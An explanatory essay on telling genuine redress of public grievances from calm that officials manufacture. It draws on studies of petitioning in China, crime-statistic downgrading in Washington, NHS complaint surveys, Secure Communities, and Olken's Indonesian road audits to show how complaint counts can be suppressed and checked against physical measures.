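# How to tell genuine redress from manipulated calm in measures of government

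## What redress is, and why a quieter public does not prove it

Most governments record how many people complain to them. Citizens report problems such as broken street lights, late pensions and rude clerks, and officials log each report, pass it to a department and eventually mark it as finished. Ministers, auditors and newspapers use the totals to judge how well an office works, and they usually take a falling total for good news. They are often right, because the surest way to stop complaints about a flooded street is to fix the flooding, but the total can also fall while the street still floods.

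Suppose two districts each have 1,000 blocked drains and receive 400 complaints a month about them. In the first, engineers clear 500 drains and complaints fall to 200. In the second, nobody clears any drains, but complaints also fall to 200 because half the callers give up after waiting forty minutes on hold, getting a reference number and hearing nothing more. If each drain draws at most one complaint, the number of complaints equals the number of real problems multiplied by the reporting rate, which is the share of real problems that people report. The reporting rate stayed at 40 per cent in the first district and fell to 20 per cent in the second, so the number of complaints alone cannot show whether the drains were cleared.

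A grievance is a harm or wrong for which a person holds someone responsible, whether or not they complain. The condition is the state of the world that the grievance is about, here the blocked drain. Redress is a change that removes the condition, such as clearing the drain, or makes up for the harm, such as paying for the ruined carpet. Suppression means lowering the number of complaints by making it expensive, risky, hard or useless to complain. Manipulated calm is any fall in expressed or felt dissatisfaction that someone brings about without redress, whether through suppression, soothing talk or a well-timed gift.

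The difficulty falls on observers, such as auditors, courts, legislatures and voters, who must judge from the record whether redress took place. They seldom visit the drain and instead read what officials wrote about it.

### The indicators, and what pressure does to them

An indicator is a recorded number that people use to judge performance. The simplest is a count of complaints. Closure rates give the share of cases that officials have marked as finished, and resolution rates give the share in which the complainant's problem went away, though offices often use the two terms loosely. Satisfaction surveys record how people say they feel about the service. Protest counts cover people who have stopped using the official channels or never trusted them.

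*Mechanical Responsiveness* (Hu, Gong and Zhao, 2025) studies online petitioning in a district of 1.12 million people in one of China's largest cities. Petitioning, or *xinfang*, is the Chinese system for taking complaints to the government outside the courts. Superiors appraise local officials on handling speed, response rate, number of repeat petitions and public satisfaction rate, among other things. Officials fail the appraisal outright if their mishandling of a case leads to a "major collective incident", the official term for serious group unrest. One petition officer, Mr Zhang, told the researchers that "completion rate is not the same as resolution rate". Completion usually means that the office followed procedure and told the petitioner the outcome. The district completed 91 per cent of its cases in a year, but fewer than a third of the published petitions in the study ended with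 the problem directly addressed.

A fall in complaints can still be evidence of redress. Its strength depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the fall if officials fixed the problem divided by its probability if they did not. Suppose complaints halve in six of every ten districts that repair their drains and in three of every ten that do not. The ratio is two, so an observer who began with even odds should now put the chance of repair at two in three. If officials who repair nothing learn to produce the same fall as often as those who make repairs, the ratio drops to one and the fall is no longer evidence of repair.

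Goodhart's law describes that slide. The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. The popular version is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Goodhart's Law*, a glossary entry by Parker, Parsons and Azevedo, credits that wording to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who examined the auditing of British universities in *'Improving ratings'* (1997).

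The slogan covers several mechanisms. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, define a Goodhart effect as a collapse, caused by optimisation, of the statistical relationship between a goal and the proxy that stands in for it. They distinguish four kinds:

- **Regressional.** Anyone who selects on an imperfect measure also selects for noise. The district with the steepest fall in complaints out of fifty probably owes some of it to a dry month.
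- **Extremal.** The measure reaches a range where the old relationship no longer holds. A district with no complaints at all may well have a dead phone line.
- **Causal.** The person in charge breaks the link by acting on the measure, as a mayor would by shortening the hotline's hours.
- **Adversarial.** Someone with different aims breaks it, for instance a manager whose bonus rides on the count.

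According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), the damage from optimizing a proxy depends on how the goal is related to the discrepancy, the gap between goal and proxy. The paper also suggests combining several proxies so that their errors average out, but its analysis excludes deliberate gaming. Complaint handling looks like a bad case on both counts. An office that cannot repair anything has the most reason to manipulate the numbers instead, and one manager can often move the complaint count, closure rate and satisfaction score together.

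Washington, D.C. is a documented example. Richard Nixon campaigned in 1968 on making the capital a model of law enforcement, and success would be measured by the FBI's Crime Index, which counted a theft only if the goods were worth $50 or more. In August 1969 the city got a new police chief, Jerry Wilson, who reportedly threatened to replace commanders who could not bring crime down. Recorded index crime in the first half of 1971 was about a sixth lower than a year earlier. *Getting the Crime Rate Down* (Seidman and Couzens, 1974) compared the number of thefts above and below the $50 line, a relation that thieves had little reason to change. The two monthly series had moved roughly in parallel since 1962. After Wilson's appointment they diverged, and the share of thefts above the line dropped sharply, although inflation was pushing that share up in other large cities. A newspaper reporter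 had already found police valuing stolen goods at around $49 when insurers paid out several hundred dollars more.

The police replied that station houses used to keep very small thefts in complaint books that never reached the central records. Wilson had abolished the books, so recorded minor thefts would have risen anyway. Seidman and Couzens excluded thefts under $5 and still found the break. They concluded that downgrading explained at least part of the fall in recorded crime, but acknowledged that their test could not settle the question for robbery. This is about as clear a demonstration as one could hope for from administrative records, and it was possible only because the police had left the records of small thefts open to inspection.

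### Remedy and reassurance

Murray Edelman's *Symbols and Political Quiescence* (1960) distinguished remedies from reassurance. It began with quiescence, the absence of political activity, because outsiders can observe it, whereas apathy is a state of mind. A group may be quiet because it is indifferent, thinks that asking is futile, or is satisfied. Satisfaction can come from resources, meaning goods or freedom to act, or from symbols suggesting that somebody has the threat under control. Edelman extended this into a general account of politics as a symbolic form in *The Symbolic Uses of Politics* (1964).

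Edelman (1973), in *The State as a Provider of Symbolic Outputs*, used the regulation of gas and electricity prices to show how symbols can calm the public. Customers would protest if private utilities raised their rates whenever they pleased, but few protest when a public commission permits the same increases. Edelman thought this happens when an issue is both worrying and hard to understand, because anxious people are eager to believe that someone is protecting them. It is unlikely when the benefit is plain, since residents who want a playground or a traffic light know when they have got one. By this reasoning, an observer can tell more easily whether people have got working drains than whether they have got fair gas prices.

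He also held that reassurance can be accurate as well as misleading, and that the officials who spread the misleading kind often believe it themselves. So calm can be manipulated even when no one has lied and the people it calms are sincerely content. His evidence that the commissions calmed the public is weaker than his evidence that they protected consumers poorly. He inferred the calming effect largely from the commissions' political survival. But he also held that they served the companies they regulated, and those companies' support might explain that survival just as well.

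Iza Ding, another political scientist, spent five months watching officials calm the public at the environmental protection bureau of a Chinese city she calls Lakeville. She had picked the city as her example of good regulation. She recounts in The China Project's *The performative state of China's environmental governance* (2022) that the staff had graduate degrees and special tablet computers but no authority to close a factory or impose a large fine. Citizens still held them responsible for the air, so they served visitors tea and acted as therapists on the telephone, under orders to keep each caller talking until satisfied. Officials who seemed unresponsive could lose their jobs.

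Ding calls this performative governance, in which the state uses words, gestures and symbols to give citizens an impression of good government. She expects it where an agency's capacity is low and public scrutiny is high. Where both are high, she expects substantive governance, which is roughly redress, and where both are low, inertia. High capacity with low scrutiny gives what she calls a paternalistic state, which may help people or prey on them. An observer can apply this scheme by asking, before reading any figures, whether the office had the power to fix the problem at all. If it had none, a fall in complaints about the problem needs some other explanation.

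The performance does not always convince people. After water pollution crises, officials in both China and Vietnam went swimming in the rivers for the cameras, and the Chinese public was easier to convince. Ding attributes the difference to access to information, since Facebook was open in Vietnam and people there could read about the officials' failures. With only two countries in the comparison, this explanation is no more than plausible.

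Hu and colleagues think Ding is partly wrong about the audience, because the officials they interviewed were working mainly for their superiors. They call this mechanical responsiveness, in which officials use digital systems to produce deliverables, such as a reply by the deadline, that show obedience to their superiors. The district's petition app, modelled on food delivery, required officials to answer within seven days or face discipline, but the requirement did not cover what the answer said. On the district's website, residents who wanted chemical plants removed because of toxic gas received a reply about a suspended rural housing project that thanked them for their understanding, and this counted as a response.

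The right indicator depends on whom officials are performing for. If they are performing for citizens, satisfaction may rise, so a survey will miss the problem. If they are performing for superiors, petitioners stay annoyed, and a survey can detect the problem that the officials' response rate hides. Hu and colleagues accept that officials do both, and their evidence comes from a single district.

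### Hard cases

The definitions are harder to apply to explanations than to drains. Suppose a pensioner complains that the office has cut her payment, and a clerk shows her that the payment date moved by a week and the amount is unchanged. She goes home content. Nothing was fixed, so this is not redress, but it is not manipulated calm either. The definition of manipulated calm should therefore require a real problem that someone left in place. Here there was none, and the observer should record a mistaken grievance and a correct answer. An explanation can be redress when the problem is that someone lacks information, as when a resident in Hu and colleagues' district asked how to apply for a newborn's health insurance and officials set out the procedure. But a true explanation can also leave the problem in place. An official who says "We have no money for drains until next year" may be honest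 and may even satisfy the caller, but the drain is still blocked.

Whether an apology alone counts as redress depends on the grievance. If a clerk insulted someone, a sincere apology may repair most of the harm, so it counts. If the complaint was about smoke from a factory, an apology is no more redress than Lakeville's tea was. One complaint can include both kinds of grievance. A construction worker in Hu and colleagues' study was angry about late wages, and then about the manner of the petition officer who told him to wait. An apology could have settled his complaint about the officer, but it would not have got him his wages.

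When an office pays someone to stay silent, the payment and the condition have to be judged separately. A payment that covers flood damage is redress for the person who receives it, even though the drain remains a problem for the neighbours. The condition of silence is suppression, because the person would lose the money by speaking. The observer also needs to know whether the sum depends on the harm done or on how much trouble the person causes the office. An office that pays a persistent caller more than a quiet neighbour with a worse flood is buying calm.

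The case of those unpaid wages also shows how a remedy could miss people who did not petition. More than 30 migrant workers petitioned, but investigators found that the site owner owed wages to more than 130. After mediation, he agreed to pay what was outstanding within ten days. If he had paid only the petitioners, they would have received genuine redress, but the complaint would have disappeared from the record with some 100 people still unpaid. Measures of redress should therefore count the people harmed, because an observer who counts complaints would score such a case as a complete success.

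Some complaints ought to fail, because no petition office can, for example, put a subway station near every house. But a complaint made from a bad motive can still be valid. Ding heard of a paper plant that reported violations by the paper plant next door, and those violations may have been real. An official's ruling that a complaint is inadmissible is not enough to show that it should fail, either. A man named Ruan told the petition office in Hu and colleagues' district that the relocation of a nearby factory had cracked his walls and roof. Officials inspected the house, ruled the complaint inadmissible and advised him to sue, in a system where courts may refuse such cases and plaintiffs rarely win. His walls were still cracked, whether or not the ruling was correct. A complaint rightly fails when someone other than the accused office has checked and found that the reported condition does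 not exist or that it involves no wrong. Those cases should be counted separately from redress, because an office that counts them as "resolved" can raise its resolution rate by turning people down.

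## How a problem becomes a complaint statistic, and where the number can be changed

A flooded street gets into the complaint figures only if somebody notices the flooding, holds somebody else responsible, decides that complaining is worth the trouble, gets through to an office and reaches a clerk who records the complaint. Some people drop out at every step, so an official can lower the total either by clearing the drain or by changing what happens at any of these steps.

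### From harm to record

*The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1980) calls the early steps naming, blaming and claiming. Naming means recognising that an experience did you harm. Blaming turns the harm into a grievance, if the injured person also believes something could be done about it. Claiming means telling the responsible party and asking for a remedy. The paper's example is shipyard workers who had installed asbestos insulation for ten years and took their trouble breathing for granted. Asbestosis became a basis for compensation claims only after the workers stopped seeing this as normal.

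Felstiner and colleagues thought that most injuries drop out at these early steps, and that other people can keep the injured from noticing. They imagined a population living downwind of a nuclear test site, where those responsible for the radiation might also control the information about it. Noticing is hard to study because asking people about their symptoms can make them notice. Medical files avoid this problem. Reviewers in the Harvard Medical Practice Study read more than 32,000 of them and found about eight injuries caused by treatment for every malpractice claim, according to Mulcahy's *Revisiting the Concept of Voice* (2024). That ratio covers all the steps, so it doesn't separate patients who never knew of the injury from patients who knew and did not sue.

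People can begin to blame someone for a harm after it has happened. After a woman in Chicago described on television how she had won damages from the police for strip-searching her over a routine traffic offence, hundreds of women telephoned the TV station with similar stories. Felstiner and colleagues wrote that the victory had "transformed shame into outrage". They suspected that laws can also have the opposite effect, and that early workers' compensation schemes may have taught American workers to leave safety to their employers, but they relied on a historian's interpretation for this and had no measurements.

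Figures on claiming come mostly from surveys. Miller and Sarat (1980), in *Grievances, Claims, and Disputes*, reported a telephone survey of about 5,000 households in five American judicial districts. Interviewers asked about serious problems in the previous three years, and for most types of problem "serious" meant that at least $1,000 was at stake. Of every 1,000 grievances, 718 led to a claim against the other party, 103 to a lawyer and 50 to a court filing. Grievances about discrimination led to only 294 claims and 8 filings per 1,000. Miller and Sarat suggested that people refused a job or a flat may feel that finding another is more urgent, and that those who complain risk a reputation as troublemakers. The figures cover only grievances that people were willing to mention to an interviewer, so they leave out people who had not noticed the harm or did not blame anyone for it.

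Kritzer (2011), in *The antecedents of disputes*, reviewed such surveys from several countries and concluded that the type of problem predicts whether people seek redress better than any other factor, including income. Anyone comparing two years should therefore check whether the mix of problems has changed. If discrimination replaces car accidents as the most common grievance, claims will probably fall even though nobody has fixed or hidden any problems.

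Surveys of patients give bleaker results. Of 1,637 householders surveyed for Mulcahy and Tritter's *Pathways, pyramids and icebergs* (1998), 860 were dissatisfied with some aspect of their care from Britain's National Health Service (NHS), 326 had told the provider, 134 thought they had made a formal complaint, and 3 had made a legal claim. For Healthwatch England's *A pain to complain* (2025), YouGov polled 2,650 adults in England who had had poor NHS care in the past year. Of these, 56 per cent had taken no action and 9 per cent had complained formally. Among those who had not complained, 34 per cent did not believe the NHS would use the complaint to improve services. Healthwatch Trafford's *NHS complaints system lets people down, warns patient champion* (2025) reports from the same poll that one in five feared complaining would affect their treatment.

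The effort of complaining also puts people off. *Silent sufferers* (Berggren, 2022) reviewed consumer research for the regulator of legal services in England and Wales, where 35 to 37 per cent of dissatisfied legal clients take no action. In one study it cites, people most often gave time and effort as their reasons for not complaining.

A low rate of formal complaints does not mean that people put up with nearly everything. Kritzer cites a study of England by Hazel Genn (1999), in which only one person in twenty with a serious legal problem did nothing about it. Genn counted any kind of action and left out problems that people thought too unimportant to act on, whereas the Healthwatch figure of 9 per cent covers only formal complaints. The share of people who "complain" varies widely with what the researcher counts as a problem and as a complaint.

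Reaching the right office is a separate obstacle. In 2018 the ombudsman that reviews NHS complaints received 112,262 enquiries. Only 29,841 were within its remit, and it turned away 24,183 of those, often because the person had not yet used the NHS's own procedure. Mulcahy points out that nobody knows how many of the people sent elsewhere arrived. Requiring people to use the NHS procedure first is defensible, since a hospital should have the chance to put things right, but people can still get lost between the offices.

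The office that receives a problem decides how to record it. Every NHS trust, a body that runs hospitals or other services, has a unit for informal concerns, but Mulcahy found that these units record cases differently and that there are no national figures. Counting rules can also distort comparisons between countries. One study ranked Germany as by far the most litigious country, but Kritzer suspects that the researcher counted cases in German labour courts and left out similar cases that went to tribunals in other countries.

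In England, polling implies far more formal complaints than the NHS records. Healthwatch's polling found that 24 per cent of adults had had poor care in the past year, and that 9 per cent of those complained formally. England has roughly 45 million adults, which implies nearly a million complainants. The NHS received 256,777 written complaints in 2024-25, according to Healthwatch England's *Urgent reform needed as NHS complaint numbers reach a new high* (2025). Some respondents probably counted a word with the receptionist as a formal complaint, and some real complaints may never have been recorded. An article in HSJ, a magazine for health managers, reports that 39 per cent complained formally in 2014. Written complaints rose 24 per cent over the decade. If the 39 and 9 per cent figures were comparable, the number of people with poor care would have had to rise more than fivefold to produce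 that increase. That is hard to believe, so the two polls probably measured different things.

### The count as a product

The steps combine into a simple formula:

recorded complaints = harms × noticing × blaming × willingness × access × recording

Harms is a number, and each of the other factors is the share of people who get through one step among those who got through the steps before it. Their product is the reporting rate. Suppose there are 1,000 harms, each affecting one person. If 80 per cent of these people notice the harm, 75 per cent of those blame someone, half of those are willing to complain, 80 per cent of those reach a channel and clerks record 75 per cent of the complaints that arrive, then the count is 1,000 × 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 180. The reporting rate is 18 per cent. Halving any one factor halves the count:

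| | At the start | Half the harms | Half the willingness | Half the recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harms | 1,000 | 500 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People who notice | 800 | 400 | 800 | 800 |
| People who blame someone | 600 | 300 | 600 | 600 |
| People willing to complain | 300 | 150 | 150 | 300 |
| People who reach a channel | 240 | 120 | 120 | 240 |
| Recorded complaints | 180 | 90 | 90 | 90 |

The official record contains only the bottom row, where the last three columns are identical, but they differ in the rows above. In the second column 300 people hold a grievance, while in the third and fourth 600 do, and 500 more people have suffered harm. Statisticians can estimate the unrecorded rows, though each method needs its own assumptions.

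The formula does not require people to go through the steps in order. Kritzer notes the psychologist Sally Lloyd-Bostock's finding that some accident victims decide to seek compensation before they decide whom to blame. The formula still works because a complaint about a real harm gets into the record only when all the conditions hold. It gives the wrong result if the count includes repeat complaints, such as when one person complains five times about one drain, or complaints about harms that did not happen, so an observer has to remove these first.

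Officials can change each factor honestly or manipulatively:

| Factor | An honest change | A manipulative change |
|---|---|---|
| Harms | Engineers clear the drains | Engineers pump the water into a district whose complaints go to another office |
| Noticing | A water company publishes its lead tests | The company withholds the tests |
| Blaming | Officials explain truthfully that a record storm caused the flood | Officials blame the storm for a drain that they forgot to clean |
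| Willingness | A hospital shows patients what it changed after earlier complaints | Staff hint that patients who complain will wait longer |
| Access | The council adds a telephone line in a second language | The council shortens the hotline's hours |
| Recording | Clerks merge duplicate reports of one drain | Clerks log complaints as "enquiries" |

Every manipulative change in the table lowers the count, but some of the honest ones would raise it, namely publishing the tests, showing patients what has changed and adding a telephone line. An office that starts to treat its complainants well can therefore look worse for a while than one that ignores them. For the same reason, the record number of NHS complaints is not in itself evidence that care has got worse.

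### When the factors move together

Secure Communities, an American deportation programme, changed two of the factors at once. From 2008, it sent the fingerprints of everyone booked into a local jail to federal immigration officials, who could ask the jail to hold a person for deportation. The government said the programme was meant to reduce crime, but police chiefs worried that immigrants would stop reporting crimes.

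*Community Engagement and Public Safety* (Gonçalves, Jácome and Weisburst, 2024) used a national survey that asks people whether they have been victims of a crime and whether they told the police, so it could estimate harm and reporting separately. Counties joined the programme at different times, mainly for technical reasons, so the researchers compared people in counties that had joined with people of the same ethnicity in counties that had not. Among Hispanic respondents, the monthly rate of victimisation rose by 16 per cent, from a base of 0.9 per cent, while the share of victims who told the police fell by 9 percentage points, from 33 per cent. The number of crimes that people both suffered and reported did not change detectably, which agrees with earlier studies of police records. Anyone with only those records would have thought that the programme made no difference to crime. Together,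 the two estimates imply a fall of about 15 per cent in reported crime rather than no change, but sampling error may explain the gap.

They also concluded that the fall in reporting caused most of the rise in crime, because offenders ran less risk of arrest. In their revised 2026 paper, they estimate that a 10 per cent fall in reporting raises offending by 7.9 per cent. Suppressing reports can therefore make the underlying problem worse. Something similar presumably happens with drains, since engineers do not know where to go if nobody calls.

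Other policies come closer to changing one factor alone. In *The Effect of Immigration Enforcement on Crime Reporting*, Jácome studied a later programme that lowered the risk of deportation for immigrants who had committed no crime but left it unchanged for those convicted of serious crimes. This gave Hispanic victims more reason to go to the police without giving serious offenders new encouragement to offend. An observer can reasonably read a rise in reports after such a change as greater willingness to report.

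### The causal paths

A policy can reach the complaint record by three routes:

- In redress, the policy changes the condition, the condition changes how people feel, and their feelings change what they report.
- In persuasion, the policy changes how people feel although the condition stays the same. It works mainly through noticing and blaming.
- In suppression and miscounting, the policy changes the record directly, through willingness, access or recording. People are as angry as before about the same flood.

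Epidemiologists face a similar problem when a treatment affects how they measure an illness. They usually draw the true value and the recorded value as separate variables in a causal diagram, as *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* describes. An arrow directly from the policy to the recorded value then represents suppression or miscounting.

A comparison of complaints before and after the policy cannot show how much of the fall came through the condition, because it combines all three routes with anything else that changed, such as a dry month. Comparing the district with similar districts that did not adopt the policy can remove the effect of the weather, but it still combines the routes. The earlier studies of Secure Communities had this problem when they used police records.

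### Separating the paths

Mediation analysis, a branch of statistics, tries to divide an effect among the paths that produced it. The variable in the middle of a path, here the condition of the drains, is the mediator. *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects* (Imai, Keele and Yamamoto, 2010) defines the effect through a mediator as the change in the outcome when the policy stays fixed and the mediator changes from the value it would have without the policy to the value it would have with it.

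Suppose a programme clears 200 of 1,000 blocked drains and also halves people's willingness to complain, so that the reporting rate drops from 18 to 9 per cent. Complaints fall by 108, from 180 to 72. At the new rate, there would have been 90 complaints if no drains had been cleared, so the repairs account for 18 of the fall and the lower willingness to complain accounts for the other 90. At the old rate, clearing 200 drains would have cut complaints from 180 to 144, so the repairs account for 36 of the fall. Both calculations are correct. They differ because a repair prevents fewer complaints when fewer people complain. The repairs' share of the fall therefore lies between a sixth and a third, depending on which reporting rate is used.

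In practice nobody ever sees a district that has the programme but has its drains in the state they would have been in without it. The analyst has to estimate that case from other districts, which takes strong assumptions. *Causal mediation analysis with one or multiple mediators* (2025) sets out the usual ones. In terms of drains, they are:

- No unmeasured factor affects both which districts get the programme and either the drains or the complaints. An energetic mayor who adopts every new scheme and also answers letters would break this assumption.
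- No unmeasured factor affects both the drains and the complaints. Poverty would break it if poor districts have worse drains and residents with less time to complain.
- Comparable districts exist with and without the programme, across the relevant states of the drains.

Choosing at random which districts get the programme keeps differences in how energetic mayors are from biasing the estimate of its effect. Poverty can still distort the relationship between blocked drains and complaints, because blocked drains are not randomly distributed across districts.

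Fear is one of the most likely ways to produce manipulated calm, but it is harder to deal with because the programme itself may change it. If the programme makes residents afraid of officials, they complain less, and they also stop telling engineers where the blockages are, so the drains get worse. *Semiparametric theory for causal mediation analysis* (2012) recounts a 2005 proof by Avin, Shpitser and Pearl that, without further assumptions, no analyst can then separate the paths, even after measuring the fear. Treating fear as a second mediator lets an analyst estimate other effects, but usually not the one that runs through the drains alone, according to *Balancing Weights for Causal Mediation Analysis* (2025).

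The usual advice is to add a sensitivity analysis, which estimates how strong a hidden factor would have to be to overturn the result. Gonçalves and colleagues used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the rise in crime came through lower reporting, and found that reporting mattered far more than changes in wages or unemployment. That result depends on similar assumptions about hidden factors, but they also found that the Hispanic share of people arrested fell after the programme began, which supports it. If poverty among Hispanic residents had caused the extra crime, that share should have risen.

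A more modest question is how many complaints the same number of blocked drains would produce with and without the programme. Imai, Keele and Yamamoto call the difference a controlled direct effect. An analyst can estimate it even when the programme causes fear, provided that the fear and the other common causes of blocked drains and complaints are measured. If 1,000 blocked drains used to produce 180 complaints and now produce 90, something other than repair has lowered the count, though it could be an honest change, such as clerks merging duplicates.

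All these methods need a measure of the condition itself. An observer who has one already knows whether anyone cleared the drains. They need mediation analysis mainly to judge how far to trust the complaint count in places nobody has inspected.

### How far a fall in complaints should change an observer's mind

An observer without the data for such an analysis can still use likelihood ratios, multiplying the starting odds by the ratio for each new piece of evidence. Suppose an auditor has inspected many past programmes and found that complaints fell in 90 per cent of the districts that repaired their drains and in 60 per cent of those that did not. The ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.6, or 1.5, so a fall in complaints raises an even chance that a district made repairs to 60 per cent.

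Suppose an engineer also checks a sample of drains and finds most of them clear. Assume the probability of this result is 0.8 if the district made repairs and 0.1 if it did not, since a lucky sample or a dry week can mislead the engineer. The result is then 8 times as likely if the district made repairs. Combined with the fall in complaints, it gives odds of 1.5 × 8, or 12 to 1, that repairs were made, which is a probability of about 92 per cent. The engineer's result alone would give 89 per cent, so the fall in complaints adds only about three percentage points.

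The multiplication is valid only if the two errors are independent, meaning that among districts that repaired nothing, those that mislead the engineer are no more likely than the rest to have falling complaints. Both signals then wrongly indicate repair in 6 per cent of unrepaired districts. If every district that misleads the engineer has also pushed down its complaints, perhaps because one manager arranged both, the figure is 10 per cent. The odds of genuine repair then drop to 7.2 to 1, about 88 per cent, and the complaint count adds no evidence of repair to the engineer's finding.

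With these numbers, an auditor learns more when complaints do not fall than when they do. Complaints fail to fall in 10 per cent of repaired districts and 40 per cent of unrepaired ones, so this result lowers the estimated chance of repair from 50 per cent to 20. But the auditor should first check whether the office has recently opened a new telephone line, since that could keep the count up even after repairs.

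The result also depends on the starting odds. If the office, like the Lakeville bureau, had little power to fix the problem, an auditor might start with a one in five chance that the problem was fixed. The same two pieces of evidence would then raise the odds to 3 to 1, or 75 per cent.

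## Measuring the problem itself instead of how people feel about it

Observers can measure many public problems without relying on anyone's opinion. They can lift the covers off a sample of drains to see whether they are clear, measure the depth of gravel on a road or the dust in a cubic metre of air, or check the date on which a pension reached a bank account. They can then compare the results with the official figures and with how people feel.

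The measure has to be close to the grievance, since a resident with a flooded cellar does not care how many inspections the council carried out. The responsible official must not control how the measurement reaches the observer. The observer also needs to know what measurement to expect from a properly finished job, because even honest builders lose some gravel on the way to the site.

### Core samples and suspicions

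In 2003 an Indonesian programme financed by a World Bank loan was giving villages grants of about $8,800, more than a typical village's annual budget, to surface their dirt roads. An elected committee in each village bought the sand, rock and gravel and hired the workers, so its members could steal by billing for rock that never arrived or for the labour of neighbours who had worked unpaid.

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) reports an experiment in 608 of these villages. After the committees finished building, engineers dug ten holes, each 40 centimetres square, at random points along each road and measured how much of each material was there. Other surveyors collected market prices in neighbouring villages and asked workers what they had earned. Nobody told the villagers about the digging until the surveyors arrived.

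Olken defined missing expenditure as

missing expenditure = ln(reported spending) − ln(estimated actual spending)

The gap averaged 0.24 in logarithms. In a village with that gap, the engineers could account for about $790 of every $1,000 that the committee reported. To avoid counting ordinary waste as theft, Olken also built four 60-metre test roads, measured the materials on the trucks, and dug the roads up later to see how much his method missed. This calibration affects the average but hardly affects comparisons between villages, because the same rate of waste adds about the same amount to every village's gap in logarithms.

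Olken (2009), in *Corruption Perceptions vs. Corruption Reality*, compared this measure with the opinions of 3,691 adults in the 477 villages with usable engineering figures. Interviewers asked how likely it was that someone had diverted money from the road project. About 36 per cent saw some likelihood or refused to answer, and Olken counted the refusals as suspicion because many who refused seemed uneasy about accusing anyone. When the amount of missing money was 10 per cent larger, the share of suspicious villagers was only 0.8 per cent larger. If that relationship is roughly linear, about 33 per cent would be suspicious where nothing was missing, against 36 per cent where the missing amount was average. One villager's suspicion would then have a likelihood ratio of about 1.1 as evidence of theft on the average scale, so it would hardly change an observer's odds.

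Suspicion probably tracked theft so weakly because villagers knew what a truckload of gravel cost but could not tell how many truckloads had gone into the road. Their suspicions rose where committees had overstated prices and barely responded where they had overstated quantities. On average the committees had overstated quantities and not prices, so nearly all the missing money was in the part of the accounts that villagers could not check. Olken suspects that the thieves chose to overstate quantities for that reason. Errors in the core samples do not seem to explain the weak link. Olken split each road's holes into two sets and used one to correct for random error in the other, and the link grew only a little stronger.

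Asking more villagers helps only if their errors differ, and some errors were common to a whole village. In villages with several ethnic groups, residents trusted each other less and suspected more corruption, yet less money was missing, so ranking villages by suspicion would have sent investigators to the wrong ones. Olken tentatively suggests that distrustful villagers went more often to the meetings where the committee had to account for its spending, and that this made theft harder. Attendance at those meetings was 22 per cent higher in the more mixed villages.

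The experiment tested ways of reducing the theft. The government's audit agency normally checked about 4 per cent of projects. In randomly chosen subdistricts it announced beforehand that it would audit every village in the study, and missing expenditure there was about 8 percentage points lower than the roughly 28 per cent elsewhere. Villagers' suspicions hardly changed, perhaps because the audits mainly reduced the overstating of quantities, which villagers had never been able to see. In other villages Olken distributed hundreds of invitations to the accountability meetings, sometimes with anonymous comment forms. Total missing expenditure stayed about the same, but suspicion rose in some of his estimates. An observer relying on opinion would have wrongly concluded that the audits achieved little and that the invitations made corruption worse.

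### Quiet cities and satisfied patients

The same comparison works even where nobody complains. Crenson's *The un-politics of air pollution* (1971) compared American cities where dirty air became a public issue with similarly dirty cities where it did not. His main pair was Gary and East Chicago, neighbouring steel towns in Indiana. East Chicago adopted air pollution controls in 1949, and Gary in 1962. U.S. Steel dominated Gary, while East Chicago had several large employers. Crenson argued that Gary's politicians avoided the subject because they expected the company to object, and that the company therefore seldom had to say anything. Using interviews with leaders in 51 cities, he also found that air pollution was less likely to become an issue where industry had a reputation for power, even after he allowed for how dirty the air was.

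The pollution readings rule out clean air as the reason Gary's residents were quiet, but they don't show who, if anyone, kept them quiet. Some residents may have decided that steelworkers' wages were worth the smoke, and two towns can differ in many ways besides the number of employers. Crenson's evidence that someone kept them quiet is a pattern across cities and an argument about what politicians feared. The readings are much stronger evidence that the pollution persisted.

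People may also be satisfied with a service that does them little good. *The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012) tested this with a national American survey that followed each person for two years. It covered 51,946 adults, with data on later deaths for 36,428. According to The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, the most satisfied quarter of patients had 9 per cent higher health spending than the least satisfied quarter and a 26 per cent greater risk of dying during the follow-up.

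Perhaps doctors please their patients by agreeing to tests and drugs that do no good. But very ill people may also see their doctors often, receive close attention, feel grateful and die anyway. Fenton and colleagues adjusted for chronic illness, patients' ratings of their own health and earlier use of care. The Primary Care Collaborative, an American health organisation, recounts that critics found these adjustments inadequate and pointed to other studies in which satisfied hospital patients were less likely to die. Fenton and colleagues replied that they had also run the analysis without the sickest patients. That deals with part of the problem, but a patient and a doctor can both know that an illness is serious even when it doesn't show up in a questionnaire.

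A more basic objection, from a UCLA presentation, is that medical care could have prevented only 21 per cent of the deaths. More than half of the deaths also came over two years after the patients had described their care, and more than half of the patients with the best experiences had worse ones a year later. Officials would find it hard to fake deaths, but deaths depend on much besides the quality of a consultation. The study is therefore weak evidence that satisfied patients got worse care. A measure more closely tied to care, such as whether diabetic patients' blood sugar came under control, would be a fairer test.

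### Who controls the instrument

A physical measurement is no better than an opinion if the official being judged can alter it. Chinese cities used to collect their own air pollution readings and send them to the central government, which judged city leaders partly on the results. Between 2012 and 2014 the government connected the monitors to a system that transmits readings in real time. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2019) uses the exact date of the change at 654 stations in 123 cities. The stations kept the same instruments and method for measuring PM10 (airborne particles, such as dust and soot, up to 10 micrometres across), but reported levels immediately rose by 35 micrograms per cubic metre, about 35 per cent of the average after the change.

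The air had not suddenly become dirtier, since neither satellite estimates of haze nor readings that American consulates took in five Chinese cities showed a jump. City officials could have disguised earlier cheating by switching to automatic monitoring early, in a season when the air usually improves, so Greenstone and colleagues separately examined the 84 cities that switched exactly on the government's deadline. Reported pollution in those cities jumped by more, 57 micrograms. Faked figures also tend to vary too little, and the standard deviation of the monthly readings rose by about 42 per cent after automation.

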